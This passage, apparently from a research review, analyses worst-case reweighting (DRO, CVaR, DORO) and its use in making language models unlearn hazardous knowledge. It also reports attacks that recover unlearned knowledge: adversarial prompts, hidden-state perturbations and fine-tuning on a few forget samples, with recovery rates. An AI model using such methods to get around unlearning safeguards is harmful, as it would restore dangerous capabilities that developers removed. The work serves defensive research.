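So every change is a multiple of the first input plus a multiple of the second. Both inputs have a zero in the third position, so c stays at 0 throughout training. Giving 99% of the weight to one example changes the path and speed of training, but if training fits both examples, it still ends at (1, 2, 0).

The general proof is the same argument with more dimensions. Suppose the n training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. All the changes to the model then lie in an n-dimensional subspace, where the n targets give n equations in n unknowns, with exactly one solution. Any reweighting that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that solution, which depends only on the starting model and the training data.

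Zhai and colleagues also show that the loss will reach zero if the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR violates the second condition if it permanently ignores some examples, which amounts to deleting them. A method that ignores an example only while its loss is low can still fit all the data and end at the same model.

To demonstrate the theorem, they trained a linear model with 784 weights on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The ordinary average gives the image of the one a sixth of the total weight. Importance weighting, which counts each group equally, gives it half, and group DRO adjusts its share during training. In all three runs the loss fell to zero, and so did the differences between the three models' weights.

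A very wide network changes so little during training that a linear model approximates it closely. Zhai and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to wide, fully connected networks with a particular random starting point. After long training with squared loss, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ordinary one shrinks at least as fast as 1/width^(1/4) as width grows. This holds for any new input of bounded size, including test examples from rare groups. They acknowledge that such networks may not represent typical ones, and the Waterbirds exception is a reason to take that caveat seriously.

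### What a penalty or an early stop changes

The conclusion depends on a near-perfect fit. The table shows how much of each example's initial error remains in a linear model with two training inputs. The inputs have length one and are at right angles, so fitting one example has no effect on the other. Two rows show training that stops after a fixed number of steps, with a learning rate of 0.2. The other two show training with a penalty of μ/2 times the squared distance from the starting model.

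| Training | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 35% and 35% | 14% and 82% |
| 500 steps | about 0% and 0% | about 0% and 0.004% |
| To convergence, μ = 0.0001 | 0.02% and 0.02% | 0.01% and 0.1% |
| To convergence, μ = 0.1 | 17% and 17% | 10% and 50% |

The weights strongly affect the model after ten steps but hardly affect it after 500. With a weak penalty, either weighting gives almost the same model, while a strong penalty forces a trade-off between fitting some examples and fitting others. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this for wide networks. If a penalised network still gets its average training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalised ordinary network by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty therefore has to worsen the fit noticeably before reweighting can make much difference, which agrees with what Sagawa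 and colleagues found on CelebA. In the six-digit experiment, the three methods produced the same model with a penalty of 0.1 and different models with a penalty of 10.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Importance weights influenced the predictions early in training, but the effect faded with more passes through the data, and a penalty restored part of it. The effect also depends on the number of parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models in which only the last layer is retrained, so the number of parameters is similar to the number of examples, and finds that the choice of weights does affect the result.

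The doctoral thesis *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) restates the theorem and draws the same conclusion, that reweighting can beat the plain average only with a very strong penalty, an early stop or a change to the training set. It adds that the result also holds for the optimisers momentum and Adam, provided that the training loss reaches zero. Momentum stays in the same subspace because it only accumulates earlier gradients. Adam rescales each parameter's update separately, which generally takes the model out of the subspace, so the proof sketched above does not cover it. This gap matters because Adam and its variants are the usual optimisers for language models. However, when Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with such a variant in the standard regime, the two objectives came within a point of each other.

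Early stopping doesn't reliably help either. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which reweighting methods did not do significantly better than ordinary training in real applications, even with early stopping.

### What this implies for a forget set

None of this work involved unlearning, so applying it here is an inference. Suppose each forget question has a target score, such as the score a retrained model would give it, and unlearning minimises the squared distance from those targets. If the model can reach every target, the same models bring both the mean and the maximum squared distance to zero. In the settings the theorem covers, every weighting also leads to the same one of those models, so a worst-case objective ends up with no advantage over an average one.

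Worst-case training doesn't help on other questions either. Suppose a linear model scores 5 on a forget question, and unlearning must lower that score to 0. The model also scores 5 on a reworded version of the question. The two inputs each have length one, and their inner product is 0.3. Unlearning the original question therefore lowers the reworded version's score by 0.3 × 5, from 5 to 3.5. Changing the weight on the original question doesn't change that result. To lower the score further, a developer would have to add the reworded question to the forget set.

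In this situation, questions that the forget set leaves out reveal the remaining knowledge. For example, the biographies that Krishnan and colleagues repeated ten times survived better than the others in sentence completion, although both groups looked forgotten on the training questions. The generalisation gap varies by group, as on CelebA. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained with RMU revealed 4% of the targeted facts when asked directly and all of them under at least one other form of question.

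Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens to facts that a forget set omits. They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and taught the model the answers to ten questions about each. They then ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. In a second run, they added five questions per author that the model had never seen. The table gives the mean probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

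| Facts | Before | Five known facts per author | With five unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forget set and known | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Same authors, omitted from the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the omitted facts only about as fast as facts about unrelated authors. Kim and colleagues conclude that training damaged the model generally and that forgetting did not spread from one fact about a person to another. An adversary that reweights the forget set can't help, because the omitted facts aren't in that set. These runs used no retain term and stopped well short of complete forgetting, so they don't test the theorem. Facts about an invented author are also largely independent of one another, whereas the connected facts that Shah and colleagues studied did seem to weaken together under gradient ascent.

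The second run shows a different way weights could matter. Adding facts the model never knew hardly improved forgetting, but it reduced the probability of retained answers from 0.658 to 0.412. If log p is the forget loss, an unknown fact should start with a low loss, so a worst-case objective would give it little weight and might avoid much of this damage. NPO would not have this advantage, because its loss starts at the same value for every answer.

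Kim and colleagues' remedy is to build a better forget set by repeatedly prompting the model for information about a person and turning its consistent answers into questions. Zhai and colleagues similarly recommend more training examples or a better starting model to improve results on rare groups. For weapons knowledge, the equivalent would be to add more wordings and neighbouring facts to the forget set before adjusting any weights.

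### The retain term

Unlearning departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways, each of which could allow a worst-case objective to make a difference. For example, the model must also keep its performance on the retain set.

The theorem can still hold when the objective includes a retain term. If the model can both reach the forget targets and fit all the retain examples, the subspace argument applies to the two sets together, and the weights again don't affect the solution. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study models with this much capacity. They point out that the original model already minimises the retain loss, so a low retain loss doesn't show whether the model has unlearned the forget set. Their method looks for changes that keep the outputs on retained examples the same, at least to a first approximation, and favours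 those that give the simplest model. To the extent that such changes exist, the model can unlearn the forget set without getting worse on the retained examples.

With language models they probably do compete. The loss on a retain set of ordinary text can't reach zero, because several words could plausibly come next. When hazardous knowledge is entangled with related science, lowering the score of a hazardous answer also raises the loss on that science, which adds to the conflict. The retain term therefore acts much like the strong penalty on CelebA. Training on an average objective may leave in place a few facts that are hard to remove without damaging other knowledge, just as the penalised bird classifier sacrificed accuracy on 56 images. A worst-case objective would push harder to remove those facts, causing more damage elsewhere.

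The damage may also be uneven. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that when most of the forget set comes from one group, such as one gender or ethnicity, accuracy for the rest of that group can fall. An average retain loss could hide this, so applying DRO to the retain set may be more useful than Shao and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Short runs and losses without a minimum

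Unlearning runs are short, often only a few passes through the forget set, because longer ones can damage the model. Developers therefore stop while the example weights still determine which answers have faded, as in the ten-step row of the table above. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds was also largest after a single pass. So BalDRO's gains on TOFU don't contradict the theorem, though some might disappear if both methods ran until every answer reached its target.

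Most forget losses also have no minimum at any finite setting of the model. The theorem for squared loss needs a point at which every error is zero, which RMU and the target-matching methods have in principle. Gradient ascent does not, because log p can fall forever. Once an answer is unlikely, log p is nearly equal to its log-odds, and in a linear model each step then moves the weights against

sum of (example weight × input)

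This direction depends on the example weights at every step, however long training continues. Under gradient ascent, then, the weights never drop out.

NPO is harder to classify because its loss approaches zero as an answer's probability falls to zero, but never reaches it. Zhai and colleagues analyse the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-way classification, which behaves the same way. The parameters of a linear model trained on this loss grow without limit, so they study the direction of the parameter vector instead of its end point. If the training loss goes to zero, this direction approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. This classifier does not depend on the example weights.

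This happens because the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident. Doubling an example's weight therefore has the same effect as moving it by a fixed distance, which becomes negligible as the model's parameters grow larger. A loss that shrinks more slowly, at a polynomial rate, does not have this property. Zhai's thesis reports that on the six digits, the directions under ordinary and reweighted training ended about 0.06 apart with the logistic loss. With a polynomial loss, the distance passed 0.22 and was still growing.

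When p is small, NPO's loss is close to

(2/γ) × (p/p₀)^γ

which also shrinks exponentially in the log-odds. By analogy, its example weights should matter less and less in a very long run. But every answer would by then have a probability near zero, far below what a retrained model would give it. At any sensible stopping point, the weights still count. Replacing NPO's tail with a polynomial one might make reweighting more effective, although the slower decay would also keep up the pressure on answers that the model has already forgotten.

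Experiments on language models confirm that the weights on a forget set can change the outcome. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared two ways of weighting the set's tokens. Putting more weight on the tokens that carry the key facts removed the knowledge more completely, while weighting tokens by how much unlearning they still needed preserved more of the model's other abilities. If the theorem's conditions had held in those runs, the two schemes would have produced nearly the same model.

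Before adopting a worst-case objective, a developer can unlearn with the ordinary average and check the highest remaining forget losses. If a few questions are still far from their targets, giving them extra weight may help. If every question has reached its target but held-out wordings still bring out the answers, the forget set needs more questions.

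## Outliers in the COMPAS data and the DORO remedy

Giving extra weight to the highest losses helps only if the examples that produce them are worth training on. Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels and some cases that fit no pattern, and a model that has learned the right pattern has its highest losses on these examples. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues show that such outliers can make DRO worse than ordinary training, even for the groups DRO is meant to protect. Their remedy is to ignore the very highest losses. This is risky in a forget set, where the highest loss may come from a dangerous fact that unlearning has failed to remove.

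### Removing a thousand records, then flipping labels

COMPAS is a set of records on criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether each person will reoffend within two years. Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,049 records using each of three objectives, which were the ordinary average loss, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. They measured accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups (white people, everyone else, men and women).

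Ordinary training reached 69.3% accuracy overall and 68.8% on the worst group. CVaR reached 68.5% and 68.2%, and chi-squared DRO 67.9% and 67.3%. Both DRO methods did slightly worse than ordinary training, even on the worst group, where they should have had the advantage. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training.

Zhai and colleagues then removed likely outliers. They trained a network to minimize the average loss, deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this with a new network on the remaining records. After five rounds, 4,049 records remained. On these, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

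The DRO training and test losses fell smoothly while the accuracy jumped around. If the optimiser were at fault, the loss should have jumped around too, as it does when the learning rate is too high. The optimiser was successfully minimising the objective, so the problem lay in what the objective emphasised. The same three training methods ran on every version of the data, so only the records had changed when the instability disappeared and returned.

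If a share ε of the examples are outliers, and their losses are all higher than the rest, CVaR at α gives them ε/α of the total weight. With α at 10%, outliers that make up 1% of the data get 10% of the weight, and outliers that make up 5% get half. On the COMPAS data with flipped labels, a network that predicted every original label correctly would have its highest losses on the flipped ones, so CVaR at any α up to 20% would train it only on wrong labels.

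The flipped labels are better evidence than the deleted records, because Zhai and colleagues chose which records to delete based on each record's loss. Reoffending is hard to predict, and a network with 69% accuracy gets about 1,550 of 5,049 records wrong. Many of the thousand deleted records were probably accurate but described people who did something unlikely. DRO may therefore be vulnerable to ordinary unpredictability as well as to errors in the data.

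### Why DRO acts like a steeper loss

A theorem by Hu and colleagues helps explain this sensitivity. They call one loss *steeper* than another if its gradient is

h(ℓ) × gradient of ℓ

where ℓ is the original loss and h is a function that is never negative, never decreases as ℓ grows, and is not constant. The theorem says that wherever DRO training settles, ordinary training on some steeper loss could settle too.

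In the proof, h is the weight by which DRO multiplies each example's gradient at the point where training settles. This weight depends only on the example's loss and never falls as the loss rises. The weighted gradients cancel out at that point, and they are also the ordinary gradients of the steeper loss.

In the KL version of DRO, the weights and the steeper loss are both proportional to exp(ℓ/β). If ℓ is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and β = 1, DRO amounts to averaging the exponential loss, e^(−m). The margin m is positive when the classifier agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. An undecided example has a margin of 0, while a mislabelled example that the classifier confidently disagrees with might have a margin of −5. The gradient with respect to the model's output is about twice as large for the mislabelled example as for the undecided one under the logistic loss,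 and about 148 times as large under the exponential loss.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets and found that KL-based DRO had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight. On satimage, the error was 30.8% with DRO and 25.2% with ordinary training. They suggest sensitivity to outliers as a possible reason.

### DORO on a batch of ten

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that up to a share ε of the training data are outliers, which can be anything at all. Each training step then works as follows:

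1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest ε × n of them, rounded down, where n is the batch size.
3. Apply DRO to the remaining examples.
4. Update the model on the resulting loss.

Suppose a batch of ten examples has losses of 6.0, 2.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the example with loss 6.0 is mislabeled. With ε at 0.1, DORO drops that example. If the DRO step is CVaR at one third, DORO then averages the three highest losses among the other nine.

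| | Weight on 6.0 | On 2.0 | On 1.6 | On 0.9 | On each of the other six | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.22 |
| CVaR, worst third | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 2.97 |
| CVaR with DORO | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 1.50 |

The mislabelled example supplies 1.8 of the 2.97 under plain CVaR and nothing under DORO. Under DORO, an example's weight still rises with its loss up to a cutoff but drops to zero above it, so DORO, unlike plain CVaR, doesn't act like a steeper loss.

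DORO drops the same number of examples from every batch, whether or not they are outliers. If 10% of the data are outliers, about 35% of random batches of ten contain none, and DORO then drops a good example. Another 26% contain at least two, so at least one outlier stays in. DORO also rounds down the number of examples to drop, so with ε at 0.01 it drops nothing from a batch smaller than 100. It would therefore have had no effect at the batch size of 16 that Ly used to re-test BalDRO.

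### CelebA and CivilComments

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on two large datasets, each with 16 overlapping groups. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, as in the work of Sagawa and colleagues. On CivilComments, it was to classify 269,038 online comments as toxic or not. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
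| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but on the two large datasets the confidence intervals overlap for every gain except that of CVaR on CelebA. Plain DRO already beat ordinary training by more than 12 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so outliers don't always cancel out its benefits. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.0% to 83.9% with chi-squared DRO, and to 82.2% when Zhai and colleagues added DORO.

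DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 points to 16.8 for CVaR, and from 19.1 to 13.0 for chi-squared DRO. It was 8.6 with ordinary training, so outliers probably explain only part of the instability.

The best value of ε on CelebA was 0.005, and larger values eventually made the worst group's accuracy fall. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data are noise. CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that drops 1% could remove the whole group if the model fits it badly. They guard against this by using group labels to choose ε, α and the stopping point. They tried several ways of choosing a model without such labels and found none satisfactory.

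The theory has a similar limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of 3 × the DORO loss and

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ is an upper bound on the root mean square loss. But for any model at all, a group with share α has a mean loss of at most σ/√α. The theorem improves on that only if ε/(1 − ε) is below α/9. For a dangerous topic that covers ten of 200 forget questions, ε would have to stay below about 0.55%, which is roughly one question.

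### A filter that keeps the outliers

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the model with the lowest DORO loss. They show that it can fail even at estimating a mean. If the loss is the squared distance from a data point to the estimate, and α is 1, DORO repeatedly drops the points furthest from the current estimate and moves the estimate towards the average of the rest.

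Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions and the clean points follow a standard normal distribution around zero, so nearly all of them lie about 100 from the centre. Suppose also that 10% of the data are outliers, all at a single point 100 from the centre. The average of all the data is then 10 from the true mean, towards the outliers. The outliers are 90 from this average and the clean points about 100.5. With ε at 0.1, DORO therefore drops only clean points, and averaging the rest moves the estimate to about 11 from the true mean. The error also grows with the number of dimensions.

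A forget set could have the same problem. If a web scrape adds hundreds of similar harmless passages, each training step moves the loss on many of them in the same direction. They may then be among the first to reach a low forget loss, and the filter would drop other passages instead.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas propose a different uncertainty set, in which the adversary moves data points by a limited average distance instead of reweighting them. For the linear models they study, the worst-case loss then equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. To handle outliers, their algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most and reduces the influence of points far out along it. In the example above, the variance is about 900 along the line to the outliers and about 1 in other directions, so the outliers stand out. Li and colleagues prove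 that the error in the worst-case loss grows only with √ε and does not depend on the number of dimensions.

The proof requires a convex loss that never changes faster than a fixed rate, so it does not cover language models. The method also still identifies outliers by how much they differ from the rest of the data, so it could mistake a small cluster of unusual dangerous facts for outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) continues the practice of filtering by fit, adding a step to its own DRO method that drops poorly fitting observations during training.

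### What a high forget loss can mean

A high loss in COMPAS means that the model's prediction disagrees with the label, whereas a high loss on a forget set means that the model still gives the answer high probability, so different kinds of noise do harm in the two settings. If a forget question comes with a false answer, the model probably never gave that answer much probability, so log p gives it little weight, just as it does for a fact the model never learned. Entries get high weight when the model gives their answers high probability, for whatever reason.

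| Why the forget loss is still high | What the entry needs | Worst-case objective | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous fact resists removal | A stronger push | Pushes harder | Drops it |
| A keyword search swept in a harmless passage | A move to the retain set | Pushes harder | Drops it |
| General knowledge is enough to answer the question | No push beyond the level of a model without the hazardous knowledge | Pushes harder | Drops it |

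Giving a high-loss example more weight, as a worst-case objective does, is right only when the example contains a dangerous fact; in the other two cases it is better to drop the example, as DORO does. Neither method can distinguish the three cases, because both use only the loss. Even when the fact is dangerous, pushing harder to remove it may be a mistake if it is entangled with knowledge worth keeping.

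In the ten-question example, DORO with ε = 0.1 drops the one answer that survives in model A. Model A then scores 0.02 and model B scores 0.15, whichever form of DRO is then applied to the remaining questions. Even the plain mean, which gives A a score of 0.108, reflects the surviving answer better.

The mistake can also persist. If the surviving answer has the highest loss in every batch that contains it, DORO drops it each time and never trains on it directly. Its loss can then fall only if training on other answers also weakens it. In a classifier, training on similar examples often helps with a hard but correct one, but Kim and colleagues' results on invented authors suggest that forgetting spreads much less reliably from one fact to another.

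### Noise in forget sets for hazardous knowledge

To set ε, a developer needs to know roughly how much of the forget set is noise. For hazardous knowledge, there is little evidence about this, and most of it is indirect.

Noise in the wording of the training texts seems to weaken unlearning very little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with altered versions of the WMDP biology texts. Unlearning with the clean texts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.9% to 32.3%. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they hid a random 30% of the tokens, and to 31.4% when a language model rewrote the texts. Unlearning became clearly weaker only when they hid more than 30%. This is probably because most of the key terms survived, since training on those terms alone worked about as well as training on the full text.

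The models trained on altered texts also missed mostly the same questions as the model trained on clean texts, with an overlap above 93%. But the clean-text model missed about 860 of the 1,273 questions, so a 7% difference could still involve about 60 questions. Average robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence about individual dangerous answers.

These alterations did not change the topic of each text, so they don't show what happens when whole passages don't belong in the forget set. Wang and colleagues print one passage from the biology forget set that reviews the use of adenoviruses to deliver vaccines against diseases such as measles and malaria. Much of it is ordinary medicine. One example can't show how common such passages are, but it does show that even an expert-curated forget set contains text that many people would want a model to keep.

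Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared the expert-curated sets with sets that GPT-4o-mini picked from large text collections. They tested two language models and three unlearning methods on two subjects, biology and cyber security. The expert sets did better in ten of the twelve comparisons on a score that combines forgetting with general ability. The table shows some of the biology results for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

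| Forget set and method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| Expert set, RMU | 30.9 | 56.9 |
| Picked by GPT-4o-mini, RMU | 31.7 | 51.4 |
| Expert set, circuit breaking | 28.0 | 59.4 |
| Picked by GPT-4o-mini, circuit breaking | 37.5 | 28.6 |

Circuit breaking with the automatically selected set nearly destroyed the model's general knowledge and still removed less of the biology. Many harmless passages in the set would explain this result, though the texts may also differ in other ways.

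A cyber security set from earlier work, scraped from relevant sources and filtered by length or keywords, did even more damage. After RMU with this set, Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. With the expert set, it fell only to 48.2%. The unlearning method and its settings can evidently do as much harm as stray passages in a poor forget set, since circuit breaking with the expert set cut the same score to 3.7%.

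Judging relevance automatically is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues had two language models compare passages from the expert biology set with passages from textbooks written by GPT-4o-mini. Both models usually rated the textbook passages as more relevant to biosecurity, yet the expert set gave better overall results in five of the six biology comparisons. A filter that kept only the most obviously relevant passages might therefore discard useful ones.

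Neither paper gives a count of the irrelevant passages, so a developer has no measured noise rate for setting ε. O'Brien and colleagues' 405 shortcut questions make up about 32% of WMDP-Bio, which gives a rough rate for questions that need little specialist knowledge. If a forget set contained such questions at that rate, an ε large enough to trim them all would also remove most surviving hazards.

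### Reviewing the tail instead of trimming it

The tail is small enough for experts to read. The WMDP questions cost around $50 each to produce. At that rate, reviewing the worst-forgotten 5% of the biology questions would cost about $3,000. Experts could separate dangerous facts from harmless passages and general knowledge, which no rule based on the loss can do. They would have to repeat the review as training changed which entries had the highest losses. The developer would also have to keep the list of the most persistent dangerous facts secret, because it would be hazardous.

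A model trained on filtered data can narrow down what the experts need to read. Suppose the unlearned model gives each of three answers with probability 0.90: a dangerous fact, a general-knowledge answer and a fact from a harmless passage. The filtered model might give the general-knowledge answer with probability 0.85 and the dangerous fact with probability 0.10. Subtracting these baselines leaves an excess of 0.05 for the general-knowledge answer and 0.80 for the dangerous fact. But if the same keywords selected both the forget set and the documents to filter out, the filtered model never read the harmless passage either. It might then also give the harmless fact with probability 0.10, which would leave the same excess of 0.80 as for the dangerous fact.

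Capping the weights limits the damage from noise without discarding any questions. CVaR already does this, since with α at 50% and 200 forget questions, no question gets more than 1% of the weight, and ten noisy ones get at most 10% in total. A hazardous question that the model still answers correctly can get twice its equal share, whereas DORO might give it none. But double the weight may not be enough to remove a fact that is hard to unlearn.

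Hu and colleagues limit the adversary differently, by making it reweight whole groups of examples. On the letter dataset, the error under the worst reweighting of the classes was 36.6% with ordinary training, 34.7% with DRO over single examples and 22.5% with DRO over classes. Grouping forget questions by topic would similarly stop one noisy question from getting much weight, but a large group can also hide a surviving hazard.

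These remedies work best together. A developer can keep DORO's sorting step but send the entries with the highest losses to experts instead of dropping them. Those entries can keep their ordinary weight until the experts decide. The developer then gives confirmed hazards extra weight, moves harmless passages to the retain set, and uses the filtered model's probability as the target for general-knowledge questions.

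## Latent adversarial unlearning: training against the worst internal perturbation

Reweighting the forget set cannot reveal an answer that the model has merely suppressed. *Latent adversarial unlearning* instead changes the loss. For each example, it searches for a small perturbation to the model's hidden state that brings the answer back, then trains the model to withhold the answer despite that perturbation. The objective still averages over examples, but uses the worst-case perturbation for each one.

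### Answers that came back

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used NPO to make Llama-3-8B forget facts about well-known people, such as Stephen King, then attacked the unlearned models with adversarial prompts. They report recovering the knowledge for 55.2% of the questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model's weights.

That figure probably overstates what the attack achieved. Yuan and colleagues score answers by ROUGE, and their best attack raised the score by about 15 points. The unlearned models already scored about 40 without an attack, so 55.2 looks like the total score under attack, including answers that unlearning never removed. The attack still restored about two fifths of the roughly 37 points that unlearning had taken off the score.

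Altering a model's hidden states can restore even more of the capability that unlearning removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that did this to an unlearned model without changing its weights. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 64.7%, about the same as the 64.4% before unlearning.

### The inner and outer steps

There are too many possible prompts to train against them all. Yuan and colleagues reason that any adversarial prompt works by shifting the model's hidden states, so they perturb those directly instead. Let h be the hidden state that the first few layers compute for a question. The objective is

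minimise the mean over examples of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of forget loss(h + δ)]

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation δ to make the answer as likely as possible, while keeping δ no longer than κ. The outer step keeps δ fixed and updates the weights to make the answer unlikely again. Yuan and colleagues add δ at layer 4 and take six inner steps per batch. The retain loss does not change.

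Let p_δ be the answer's probability with the worst perturbation in place. *AdvGA*, the gradient ascent variant, uses log p_δ as the forget loss. *AdvNPO* puts p_δ into the NPO loss:

(2/γ) log(1 + (p_δ/p₀)^γ)

Suppose the probabilities of two answers have both fallen from 0.90 to 0.02, but a perturbation can raise the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.03. With γ at 1, plain NPO gives both answers a multiplier of 0.04. AdvNPO gives the first 0.80 and the second 0.06, so it keeps training strongly against the first, which was only suppressed, and only weakly against the second.

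Some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst perturbation. In a test on one unlearned model, a small random δ with no inner steps improved forgetting. Adding inner steps helped at first, but too many made forgetting worse. Perturbing early layers worked best, while perturbing the input embeddings had no benefit.

### Forgetting and utility

The main results come from RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people. The table shows average ROUGE scores on the facts to forget and on neighbouring facts that the model should keep. "KL" marks a retain term that keeps predictions close to the original model's.

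| Method | Llama-3-8B, forget | Llama-3-8B, neighbours | Llama-3.1-8B, forget | Llama-3.1-8B, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| NPO with KL | 45.4 | 77.6 | 41.4 | 71.6 |
| AdvNPO with KL | 19.5 | 69.4 | 20.7 | 63.0 |

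AdvNPO at least halved the remaining score in every case, but it also lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 8 to 12 points. General ability barely changed. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the reasoning score was 40.5 after NPO and 39.3 after AdvNPO. AdvGA did more harm on Llama-3.1-8B, where it reduced factual accuracy from 61.2 to 28.8, compared with 48.7 after plain gradient ascent.

These averages do not show that AdvNPO forgets more selectively than NPO. With the KL term on Llama-3-8B, NPO removed 31.5 points of target knowledge and lost 10.0 points on neighbouring facts. AdvNPO removed 57.4 and lost 18.2, which is the same ratio. A longer or stronger NPO run might have produced similar results.

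The attack results are better evidence for the method. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their adversarial prompts, the scores of models trained with plain NPO rose almost twice as much as those of models trained with AdvNPO. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), recent studies treat resistance to such fine-tuning as the primary criterion for robust unlearning.

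### Guarding against small weight changes

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, perturb the weights during training:

minimise [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of mean forget loss(weights + δ)] + λ × retain loss(weights)

For a small δ, the forget loss changes by roughly the inner product of δ and the gradient g. The worst δ therefore points along g at full length, which makes it ρg/‖g‖, and the loss rises by ρ‖g‖. The objective is then approximately

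forget loss + ρ × length of its gradient

so it favours models whose forget loss is both low and flat. This is *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method that other researchers developed to help models generalise. It needs two gradients per step, the first to find δ and the second to update the model.

Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn the WMDP biology texts, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a few samples from the forget set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio afterwards.

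| Method | No fine-tuning | 20 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO, random weight changes | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |

The second row averages the forget loss over random weight changes, so the last two rows compare an average objective over perturbations with a worst-case one. The worst-case objective did better against all three attacks shown and tied on a fourth, which used 40 samples. A random change to billions of weights is nearly at right angles to the gradient, which may be why it is a weaker test of the model.

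The protection is still limited. After one pass over 60 samples, NPO with SAM had regained most of the lost accuracy, whereas accuracy stayed at 36% with the method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, in what appears to be the same test. SAM guards against weight changes up to length ρ, but an attacker can train past that distance. A larger ρ would cover larger changes, but Fan and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 interfered with unlearning.

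### Later tests of relearning

Later results for SAM have been less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of held-out test as the earlier CIR study, retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and scoring them on the rest. SAM sometimes reduced the recovery slightly, but often general ability fell too.

They trace the problem to the directions in which hidden states change. Unlearning mostly alters the few directions along which the forget texts already vary most, and fine-tuning reverses those changes fastest. In their linearised model, the share of a change that fine-tuning undoes is about

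1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1, thirty steps undo 95% of the change. If it is 0.001, they undo 3%. Their method removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so that training has to work through the others. Combined with CIR, it held accuracy on WMDP-Cyber to 31.6% after retraining, up from 25.9%. RMU alone went from 28.7% to 54.6%.

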